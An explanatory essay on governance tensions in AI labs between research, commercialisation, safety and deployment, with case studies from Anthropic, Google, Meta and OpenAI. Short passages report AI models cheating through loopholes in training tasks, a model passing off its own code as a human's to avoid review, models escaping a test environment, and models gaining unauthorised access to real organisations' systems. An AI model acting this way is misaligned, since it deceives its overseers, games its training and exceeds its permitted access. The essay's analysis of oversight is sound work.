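# Governance tensions in AI labs between research and development, commercialisation, safety and implementation

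## What AI labs have to balance, and who decides

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI division of Meta. A lab does four kinds of work. Research and development makes models more capable through training runs and experiments. Commercialisation uses models to bring in money through products, contracts and investment. Safety work finds, prevents and monitors harm from models, which ranges from everyday problems such as bad medical advice to the loss of human control over a system. Implementation means putting a model into use, setting its behaviour and limits there, and then monitoring and correcting it.

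Research and development, commercialisation, safety and implementation all draw on the same computing power, small pool of specialists and time. The industry's best-known disputes involve how to divide these resources and who has the authority to decide, from one over a Google research paper in 2020 to one over a training run that OpenAI paused in 2026.

### Why the four kinds of work need one another

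Research needs money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Contracts on that scale secure the machines researchers want, but many also bind the company for years. Only sales or new investment can cover the payments, so postponing a product becomes expensive.

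Research needs safety work too. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If a task contains a loophole, the model may learn to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company checks its training tasks for loopholes beforehand. The checks found many faults, which staff fixed, but some remained and the model trained on them. A model that cheats less is both safer and a better product, but the checks take people and time before a training run can start.

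Safety and sales affect each other most visibly when a lab launches a model. In June 2026 Anthropic put a model called Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model credits new classifiers with making a safe general release possible. These programs detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects, which an older, weaker model then answers in Anthropic's own apps. The safeguards therefore opened a market for the product, but they also made it worse for some customers. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told the news site Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

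Finally, implementation provides evidence that laboratory tests miss. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5, the version of the same model without those restrictions, it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic learned something from this about how fit the model is to replace engineers, but it did so by giving the model actual work inside the company, where a fault can do real damage.

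### One model, from training to monitoring

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic completed in early 2026, is a convenient case study because the company published a long account of its decisions.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and continues with post-training, which shapes it into an assistant. During training, people at a lab mostly compete for computing power and staff. A large run uses machines that others want for smaller experiments, safety tests or serving customers. Research leaders usually propose how to divide these resources and the chief executive decides, through a process outsiders rarely see. Mythos Preview showed signs of very strong capabilities early in training. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the document a lab publishes about a model's tests and risks, that these signs worried it enough to change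 its usual procedure.

The change concerned internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Labs use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). They do this partly to test the models and partly because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff, and a model that does some of the researchers' work helps a lab build its next model sooner. Stix and colleagues expect this advantage to tempt companies to keep their best systems from customers altogether.

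People disagree about how long a lab should spend reviewing a model before using it. Before Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend. This was the company's first such review, and it was meant to guard against damage to the company's own systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Whether one day is enough for such a review is debatable. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights the review and Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier, internal versions of the model, which the public never used.

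An AI company's own managers decide on internal deployment, and few outsiders are in a position to object. A faulty public product draws complaints, and companies often respond to them, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals. California now requires large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects that existing rules leave open what developers should disclose about these deployments. The labs' own policies on internal use can be narrow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, applies to internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

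Testing overlaps with internal use, and the dispute shifts towards a judgement about how much evidence is enough. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests that they no longer showed the limits of its abilities. The company fell back on trends across models and on the impressions of its staff, which it called "inherently subjective". Its specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who works under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), then makes the final judgement about risk.

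That determination does not settle the launch decision. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic released it in April 2026 only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. The company stated that the RSP did not require this restriction. It wrote "We decided" without naming the person or office responsible. The tightest limit on the model was therefore at management's discretion, and the RSP did not prevent management from lifting it.

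At a launch, people argue about revenue, dates, and how much harmless use to give up to block harmful use. Fable 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained that it had prioritised the classifiers' robustness and coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would improve their precision afterwards. A less precise classifier catches more harmless requests, so the earlier launch made the model less useful to some customers. People also argue about what to publish. Anthropic removed passages from its public risk update on Mythos Preview, some because they might help people misuse models and some because they were commercially sensitive. It let its technical staff read the full text, promised access to some outside reviewers, and asked both groups to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. Readers without that access can't judge the cuts for themselves.

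After launch, the lab monitors the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a demanding standard, under which a developer should reassess the risk once its safeguards are in place and, if the risk remains unacceptable, add more safeguards, halt the deployment or recall the model. A lab can recall a model that runs on its own servers, but recall is close to impossible once people have downloaded it. In practice, most corrections are smaller, and product and safety teams handle them. At OpenAI, internal teams investigate an incident, and the company then works out whether law or a voluntary commitment obliges it to tell anyone outside.

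Monitoring can also lead a lab to revise an earlier judgement. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Nobody at the company had noticed the incidents when they happened, which suggests that its earlier rating was lower partly because it had not looked for them.

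### Who can advise and who can stop a launch

The same few instruments of governance recur from lab to lab.

| Instrument | What it is | Its power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | The body with legal authority over the company; it appoints and dismisses the chief executive | Can order a delay, but depends heavily on what management tells it |
| Chief executive | The person who runs the company and divides its money, staff and computing power | Usually has the last word in practice |
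| Public benefit corporation | A for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests | Gives directors room to prefer caution, without obliging them to |
| Nonprofit control | An arrangement in which a nonprofit has power over a company, usually by choosing its directors; OpenAI has a version of it | Works through the board |
| Safety framework | A lab's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards | Sets conditions in advance, which the lab can later rewrite |
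| Internal safety committee | A group of staff or directors that reviews risks | Varies: some only advise, some can delay a release |
| Third-party evaluator | An outside organisation with access to test models or examine safety practices | Reports what it finds; normally cannot stop anything |

Whether a body can stop a launch or only advise on it matters more than its title, because a company can go ahead despite an advisory body's objections. OpenAI has both kinds of body. Under its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's top leadership approves or rejects them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. It can also delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) stated in an update for that year's AI summit in Paris.

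Some labs are less explicit about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta's framework 25 per cent for reporting on its governance structure. In the framework, Meta promised that "senior decision-makers" would take part throughout, but gave too little detail on which bodies were involved.

Even a written power to stop a project may give little real control. Rosenbacke and colleagues reserve the word "control" for cases where identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to intervene while it can still change the outcome. They call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". This is probably a little too strict, since a veto can work without being used if managers drop plans they expect a committee to block. They partly concede this when they write that the most telling number is how many decisions changed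 after a challenge, before any stop was needed. But their standard does expose a common weakness, because a committee that first sees a launch plan the evening before the launch has very little control, whatever its charter allows.

Outsiders have less power over these decisions. At most labs, an outside body can ask, warn or publish, but the lab largely decides how much that body gets to see. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts. Anthropic goes somewhat further and includes outside testers' findings in its launch decisions, but only as advice.

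One argument for leaving the final decision with management is that managers know the systems best and are accountable for the cost of needless delays. Another is that a lab that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer. But every lab can always make this second argument, and if all of them accept it, they all move faster than any of them thinks wise. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the present situation this way. Labs do sometimes pause on their own, however. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

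### Decoupling and ethical fading

Two ideas from research on organisations help explain how a lab can act against its own safety rules even when people there believe in them.

Decoupling means that formal rules do not govern actual practice. In the classic explanation, from the 1970s, an organisation adopts certain structures because investors, regulators and the public expect a respectable organisation to have them. Rules meant to win outsiders' trust often fit badly with the daily work, and following them to the letter would be slow and costly. The organisation therefore keeps the rules, lets staff work differently, and avoids checking too closely whether practice matches them. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff may sincerely support a review procedure and still work around it to meet a deadline.

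*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) applies this line of thought to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong argues that competition weakens ethical oversight that formally remains in place. In this account, review teams can only advise, shorter development cycles leave them little time, and responsibility is spread across engineering, legal, policy and product departments. The evidence comes from company documents, public statements and reports of governance disputes, which can show that a team lost authority but are much weaker evidence of why. Because all four companies had well-known controversies, the comparison also cannot show how often oversight holds up.

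Ethical fading is a psychological process in which people lose sight of the moral side of a decision because other goals occupy their attention. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, traced it to self-deception, which is easier when people use euphemisms or slide into unethical conduct through many small steps. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, give the example of traders who recommended Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund. The traders knew that its steady gains were statistically impossible and began to wonder about them, but stopped themselves.

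Some of the experiments that Rees and colleagues review tested conditions an AI lab would recognise, such as larger rewards and time pressure. Negotiators who could win 100 dollars misrepresented their information more often than those who could win one dollar. In another study, people facing a loss were more likely to lie and to gather insider information than people facing a gain, but only under time pressure. The participants were negotiators in experiments, and their situation was very different from that of executives responding to a rival's launch. Others had often read the results as deliberate greed, but Rees and colleagues interpret them as ethical fading. They also argue that people think about their principles when they predict their own conduct, but about what is practical when they have to act. If they are right, this is a problem for safety frameworks, which a lab writes in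 advance and has to apply in the week of a launch.

Decoupling leaves evidence in the form of a written rule and an action that departs from it. Fading is very hard to prove from outside, since at most the minutes will lack a question one would expect to find there. It is also possible that neither took place, and that people saw the risk, weighed it and disagreed. Anthropic's choice to ship Fable 5 with imprecise classifiers looks like this last case, because the company wrote the trade-off down.

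To tell these apart in an actual dispute, one has to ask what conflicted, who could decide, what they decided and what evidence survives. The last question is often the hardest to answer, because much of what outsiders know about a lab's decisions comes from the lab itself, from former staff, or from documents that a lawsuit made public. Companies choose what to publish, former staff saw only part of what happened, and lawyers select documents to win a case.

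## Google and Meta: research laboratories inside product companies

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and both built large AI research laboratories long before they had AI models to sell. Google had Google Brain, part of its research division in California, and DeepMind, a London company it bought in 2014. Meta, then called Facebook, opened a research group called FAIR in 2013. Researchers at these laboratories published much as academics do, which helped the companies recruit them. Publishing became more contentious once the research bore directly on products. A 2020 dispute at Google over a paper is an unusually good example because emails from both sides became public.

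### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social harms of AI. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the team had some influence. It got Gmail to stop suggesting "he" in replies to messages that mentioned an engineer. It also helped persuade Google to limit face recognition to public figures and sell it only to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold it for almost any use. But the team had no authority over products, and Mitchell sometimes coded safeguards herself because nobody had assigned engineers to the work.

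In September 2020 Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models, the text-predicting systems that now underlie chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) drew on earlier studies rather than new experiments to ask whether developers had thought enough about the risks of making these models ever larger. One study it cited estimated that training a single model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The paper argued that the people most exposed to climate change gain little from models that work mainly in English. It also argued that text from the internet overrepresents young people and rich countries, and that the collections had become too large for anyone to document or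 check for bias. Another risk was that people tend to read meaning into fluent text even when the system that produced it has no understanding. The paper recommended that developers weigh the costs first and collect only as much data as they could document.

This advice conflicted with Google's commercial plans. Google had used its own language model, BERT, to interpret search queries since 2019, and a search executive said at the time that the advertising team was surely applying it too. The draft mentioned BERT more than a dozen times. One employee who knew Google's review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it got to search and advertising.

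Google had also just tightened its rules. A Reuters investigation, published in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), found that researchers now had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases Google asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. Their draft raised the concern that such software could lead to political polarisation, while the published version said that it could promote accurate information and fairness. Reuters could not determine whether the Stochastic Parrots paper went through this special review.

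The two sides also disagree about the ordinary review. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints his email and one from Gebru. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the project before starting it, had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, and in two months had heard nothing from those teams except requests for updates. Both accounts could be accurate, since telling colleagues about a paper is different from submitting it for review. Dean had known of the paper since October, when he told Gebru that he would learn from reading it.

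In late November, Megan Kacholia, an executive two levels above Gebru, called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her until the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then received a list of objections that he could read to her but not hand over. According to Gebru's notes, the objections were that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems it described. Gebru replied with six pages of comments and asked how she could revise the paper.

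Dean said publicly that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that the draft had 128 references and mentioned several such efforts, though the authors considered them insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the paper. Dean may still have been right that relevant work was missing, but Google asked for a retraction, whereas authors usually fix such omissions by adding the missing work.

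The managers were therefore probably worried about more than scholarship. It is harder to say whether they were protecting search revenue. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper. Some employees suspected a turf dispute with other responsible-AI teams, which worked more closely with product groups. Google said it was secretive because managers feared Gebru would circulate their feedback inside the company.

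### Whether Gebru resigned, and why Mitchell left

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave once she had time to prepare her team. In the other, to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference, and accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices".

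Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed. She added that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google has maintained ever since that it accepted Gebru's resignation, while Gebru says that Google fired her.

The emails support Gebru on the main point. She had made a conditional offer to leave at a later date, and Google ended her employment at once, partly because of something else she had written. If Google had only been accepting her resignation, it would have had no need to complain about her conduct. Google's account still has some basis, because she raised the possibility of leaving and tied it to demands that the company was free to refuse.

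There is less public evidence about Mitchell's case. After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a program to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement reported in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell told CNN that most of this was "news to me", in a report that KTVZ also ran as *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*. Google may well have had a real security breach, but it published too little for outsiders to judge whether dismissal was proportionate.

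Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that, on the day Google fired Mitchell, it told staff it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit but declined to say what the inquiry had found. Google had just brought its responsible-AI teams together under Marian Croak, an engineering executive who would report to Dean (Grant and Bass, 2021). A Google source told Simonite that research on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. This could catch errors about how products work, but it also gave product teams more influence over research that might criticise their products.

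The paper came out in March 2021 with no Google affiliation listed. Gebru listed her affiliation as Black in AI, a group she had co-founded, and another author appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

Frimpong includes the departures from Google among recent examples of tension over ethical oversight. The Ethical AI team lacked engineers and was left out of meetings, which fits his idea that competition gradually weakens such oversight. The dispute over the paper fits less well, because an executive directly ordered its authors to withdraw it, and Frimpong distinguishes this gradual loss of influence from intentional censorship.

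### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders sought legal protection from this kind of intervention and negotiated with Google for years over a more independent structure. One idea was to give DeepMind the legal form of a nonprofit, since they argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind*, reports that the founders had also proposed a partial spin-out, but that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review the laboratory's work instead.

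Google had good reasons to refuse DeepMind independence. It had paid for years of research that produced little revenue, and DeepMind's 2019 accounts show that its parent waived a debt of about £1.1 billion. Few investors would put in that much and then give up control. The founders had also sold the company before securing independence, so they had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving.

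At first Google was cautious with its chatbots. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Dean told staff that a large company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively, CNBC reported. Management nevertheless declared a "code red" out of concern for the search business. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the combination would "significantly accelerate our progress", according to *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. DeepMind's leaders had wanted more distance from Google, and two years later they were responsible for Gemini, the model many Google products would depend on.

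For a while the merger appeared to work. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025 and prompted OpenAI to declare a code red of its own, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Pichai had also brought the laboratory closer to the product teams by making its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect. A memo seen by Reuters gave the aims as "more seamless integration" and "faster iteration". Kavukcuoglu now reported to Pichai in one role and to Hassabis in the other.

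In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Pichai, but without the title of chief executive. Dean left with several colleagues to found a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

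Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced him out (*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, 2026). In a memo quoted by Euronext, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could concentrate on the future of artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches human intelligence. Hassabis may well have wanted to go, but Google could have appointed another chief executive for DeepMind. It chose not to, which put the laboratory more directly under Pichai.

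The reshuffle came at a difficult time for Google, which had promised the model Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and still had not released it in early August. One engineer traced the problem to the previous summer, when Google concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding. If the engineer is right, the parent company's existing business distorted the research agenda in a way that was bad even for business. Nolan's evidence deserves some caution because it comes from four current and former employees at a low point for morale.

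### Publication rules and a late model card

DeepMind also became more careful about what it published. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that generative AI papers the company considered strategic could face a six-month embargo. Researchers had to convince several staff members before they could publish a paper. One researcher doubted that the company would now publish the transformer, the 2017 Google design used in nearly all large language models. Some interviewees said that DeepMind had held back research that compared Gemini unfavourably with a competitor.

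Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A company has reason to keep a new method from its competitors, and delaying publication can also give engineers time to fix a security flaw. But when the same reviewers can withhold both trade secrets and unflattering results, outsiders cannot tell which are being withheld.

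In 2025, Google faced a dispute over safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on 25 March without a model card, a short document similar to a system card. Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators had introduced model cards in 2019, and Google's cloud division had adopted them. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a card in mid-April, earlier than it had indicated. Outside experts complained that the card was thin and left out the results of tests under Google's safety framework. Google published a fuller technical report in June.

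In August 2025, sixty British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the transparency commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google answered that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Late publication does not show that the testing was late or poor. Google's defence is weakest where it calls the model "experimental", because anyone with a free account could use it within days of its release. The label does not change the model's ability to cause harm. During those weeks, Google got feedback from a very large number of users, while outside researchers had little information to check its assurances against.

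### Meta's research group and its product teams

At first, Meta separated research from products more sharply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, founded its research lab, FAIR, on the principle that researchers should choose long-term problems and publish their results. FAIR developed PyTorch, free software that researchers use to build and train models. In February 2023 it released Llama, a language model, and Meta gave other researchers the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. That month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a separate group, GenAI, to turn such models into products. GenAI took charge of later versions of Llama.

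This arrangement kept product deadlines away from FAIR, but it also put the company's most urgent project outside FAIR. Former employees told Fortune in April 2025 that FAIR was "dying a slow death". LeCun disagreed and called the change a new beginning, in which FAIR could return to long-term research. Meta had already moved safety staff towards products in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team and sent most of the members to GenAI, saying this would help it prevent harm as the technology spread.

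The pressure on GenAI became visible with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised a high score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The model that ranked second was a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not offer for download. The public version ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had disclosed in its launch material that the second-place version was "experimental", but LMArena said Meta's reading of its rules did not match what it expected from developers.

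Meta also denied a rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026, after leaving the company, LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions for different tests. LeCun was in a position to hear what had happened, but he had not run the Llama 4 project and had by then fallen out with Meta's new AI leadership. The difference between the two LMArena rankings is better evidence. It shows that the advertised score was a poor guide to the model people could download, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them.

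According to LeCun, Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR became part of it. Meta assigned a new group, TBD Lab, to build the most capable models, and offered some researchers unusually high pay to join.

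In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in FAIR, its older research group, and in its AI product and infrastructure teams. It spared the newer TBD Lab, which was still hiring. Wang explained in a memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". This is a reasonable argument for a company that thinks it has become slow, but a smaller team also has fewer people who might question a decision.

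LeCun announced his departure in November 2025 and founded a company to work on models that learn how the physical world behaves. He had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, so he had a scientific reason to leave an organisation that was investing heavily in them. Publication policy also seems to have contributed. The Information had reported in October that FAIR's papers now faced additional review and that LeCun had considered resigning over it.

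Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its new Muse models, in April 2026. It kept the weights private but said it hoped to open later versions. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that open models were the best way forward for AI, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. The head of the testing firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan that by August 2026 Meta was ahead of Google on a general index of model performance.

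Meta still does open research, but over a narrower range. In November 2025, a month after the job cuts, it published the weights of SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images and video. It has been more protective of the general-purpose models with which it competes directly against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Google makes a similar distinction at DeepMind, which suggests that a result's commercial value now affects its chances of publication more than either laboratory's traditions do.

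### What a parent company gives and what it can take back

Google and Meta have a serious case for integrating research with product development. When Pichai announced the changes of August 2026, he pointed to Google's computing power and the Gemini app's more than 950 million monthly users (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Few independent laboratories could match either. BERT went from a research paper to Google's search engine in about a year and improved its handling of long queries for a huge number of people. The transformer also supports the case for integration, because Google invented it but a competitor used it to build the first hugely popular chatbot.

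Even LeCun's criticism of Meta partly supports integration. He complained that the product group had ignored new ideas from FAIR and preferred safe, proven ones. Researchers who work far from products may keep their freedom but lose much of their influence over what the company builds.

Income from a parent company's other businesses can also allow its AI lab to be more patient. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that having the best model is nearly a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without it. In principle, this should make it easier for Google to hold a model back for safety reasons. Its caution with chatbots before 2023 is some evidence that it once did, although Dean attributed that caution to concern about reputation. Google gave up that caution when its search business came under serious threat.

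Google and Meta keep control over almost everything their laboratories need. Google refused to give DeepMind separate legal status, and Meta moved its most important project away from FAIR and later cut FAIR's staff. Both companies tightened their rules on publication. Google treated its laboratory better in one important respect. It put DeepMind's own leaders in charge of its main model, whereas Meta brought in an outsider to lead a new organisation above FAIR. But neither laboratory had an independent right to its budget or a veto over its parent's decisions.

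Some researchers have considerable power because they can leave. In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. One engineer told Nolan that the company was paying some staff large bonuses to stay. Researchers who criticise a product have much less of this power. After Gebru and Mitchell left, Google emphasised that their team was a small part of its work on responsible AI and that hundreds of other people remained.

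## OpenAI's change from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders tried to secure legal independence at the start, whereas DeepMind's founders sought it after selling their company. In 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit, an organisation without shareholders, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They worried about one person or a for-profit company controlling such a technology, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

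By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not be enough. They wanted a for-profit arm that could raise money and attract researchers, but they disagreed about who should run it. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

### A company with a cap on profits

In March 2019 the remaining founders created OpenAI LP, which they called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. A charity can't offer investors a return or give its staff shares. An ordinary company can do both, but its investors would expect it to put their returns first.

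The new company employed most of OpenAI's staff, about 100 people at the time, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake.

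Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch used the example of a $10 million investment, which could return up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the $500 million above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

A cap of 100 times their investment left investors with nearly the same incentives as in any other start-up, since very few investments return that much. The cap only mattered if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, the outcome its founders had in mind. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, but it would not tell Fortune (2019) what cap applied to Microsoft, its most important investor. In 2023 The Economist reported that a rule change would let the cap rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years.

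### Limits on sharing GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI was also becoming less willing to share its models. In February 2019, a month before it announced the new company, it described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and objected that outside researchers could not study the full model while it was withheld. The delay did give OpenAI time to look for misuse, and OpenAI had no sales to protect because it was not selling GPT-2.

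Restricting access to GPT-3 in 2020 served both safety and revenue. OpenAI published a paper about the 175-billion-parameter model but did not release the weights. Customers instead sent text to the model through a programming interface and received its continuation. This let OpenAI review what customers planned to build and cut off anyone who misused the model. OpenAI could also charge for every use, and it said the product would help pay for its research. Fifteen months earlier, it had written that it would do the most good by working only on new technology, not products.

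Keeping GPT-3 closed served both to prevent misuse and to protect its commercial value, so the decision is weak evidence of which mattered more to OpenAI. Later events are slightly more informative. By the summer of 2022, anyone could download BLOOM, a model of about the same size built by an international group of researchers. Withholding GPT-3 no longer prevented much misuse, but OpenAI continued to do it. Commercial value is the more likely reason by then, though OpenAI could still argue that GPT-3 was better than BLOOM and so more useful to criminals.

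Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He resigned at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Amodei has said that he left because he disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop and sell such models responsibly, and no longer wanted to argue for his approach inside someone else's organisation. He has denied the common explanation that the split was a protest against Microsoft's investment.

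### The plan to separate the company from the nonprofit

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, but after the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI needed far more money. New investors disliked the cap on returns and a board that had no duty to them. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of a very large investment conditional on OpenAI adopting a new structure by the end of 2025.

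In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and fund charitable work in health care, education and science, but would no longer oversee the corporation.

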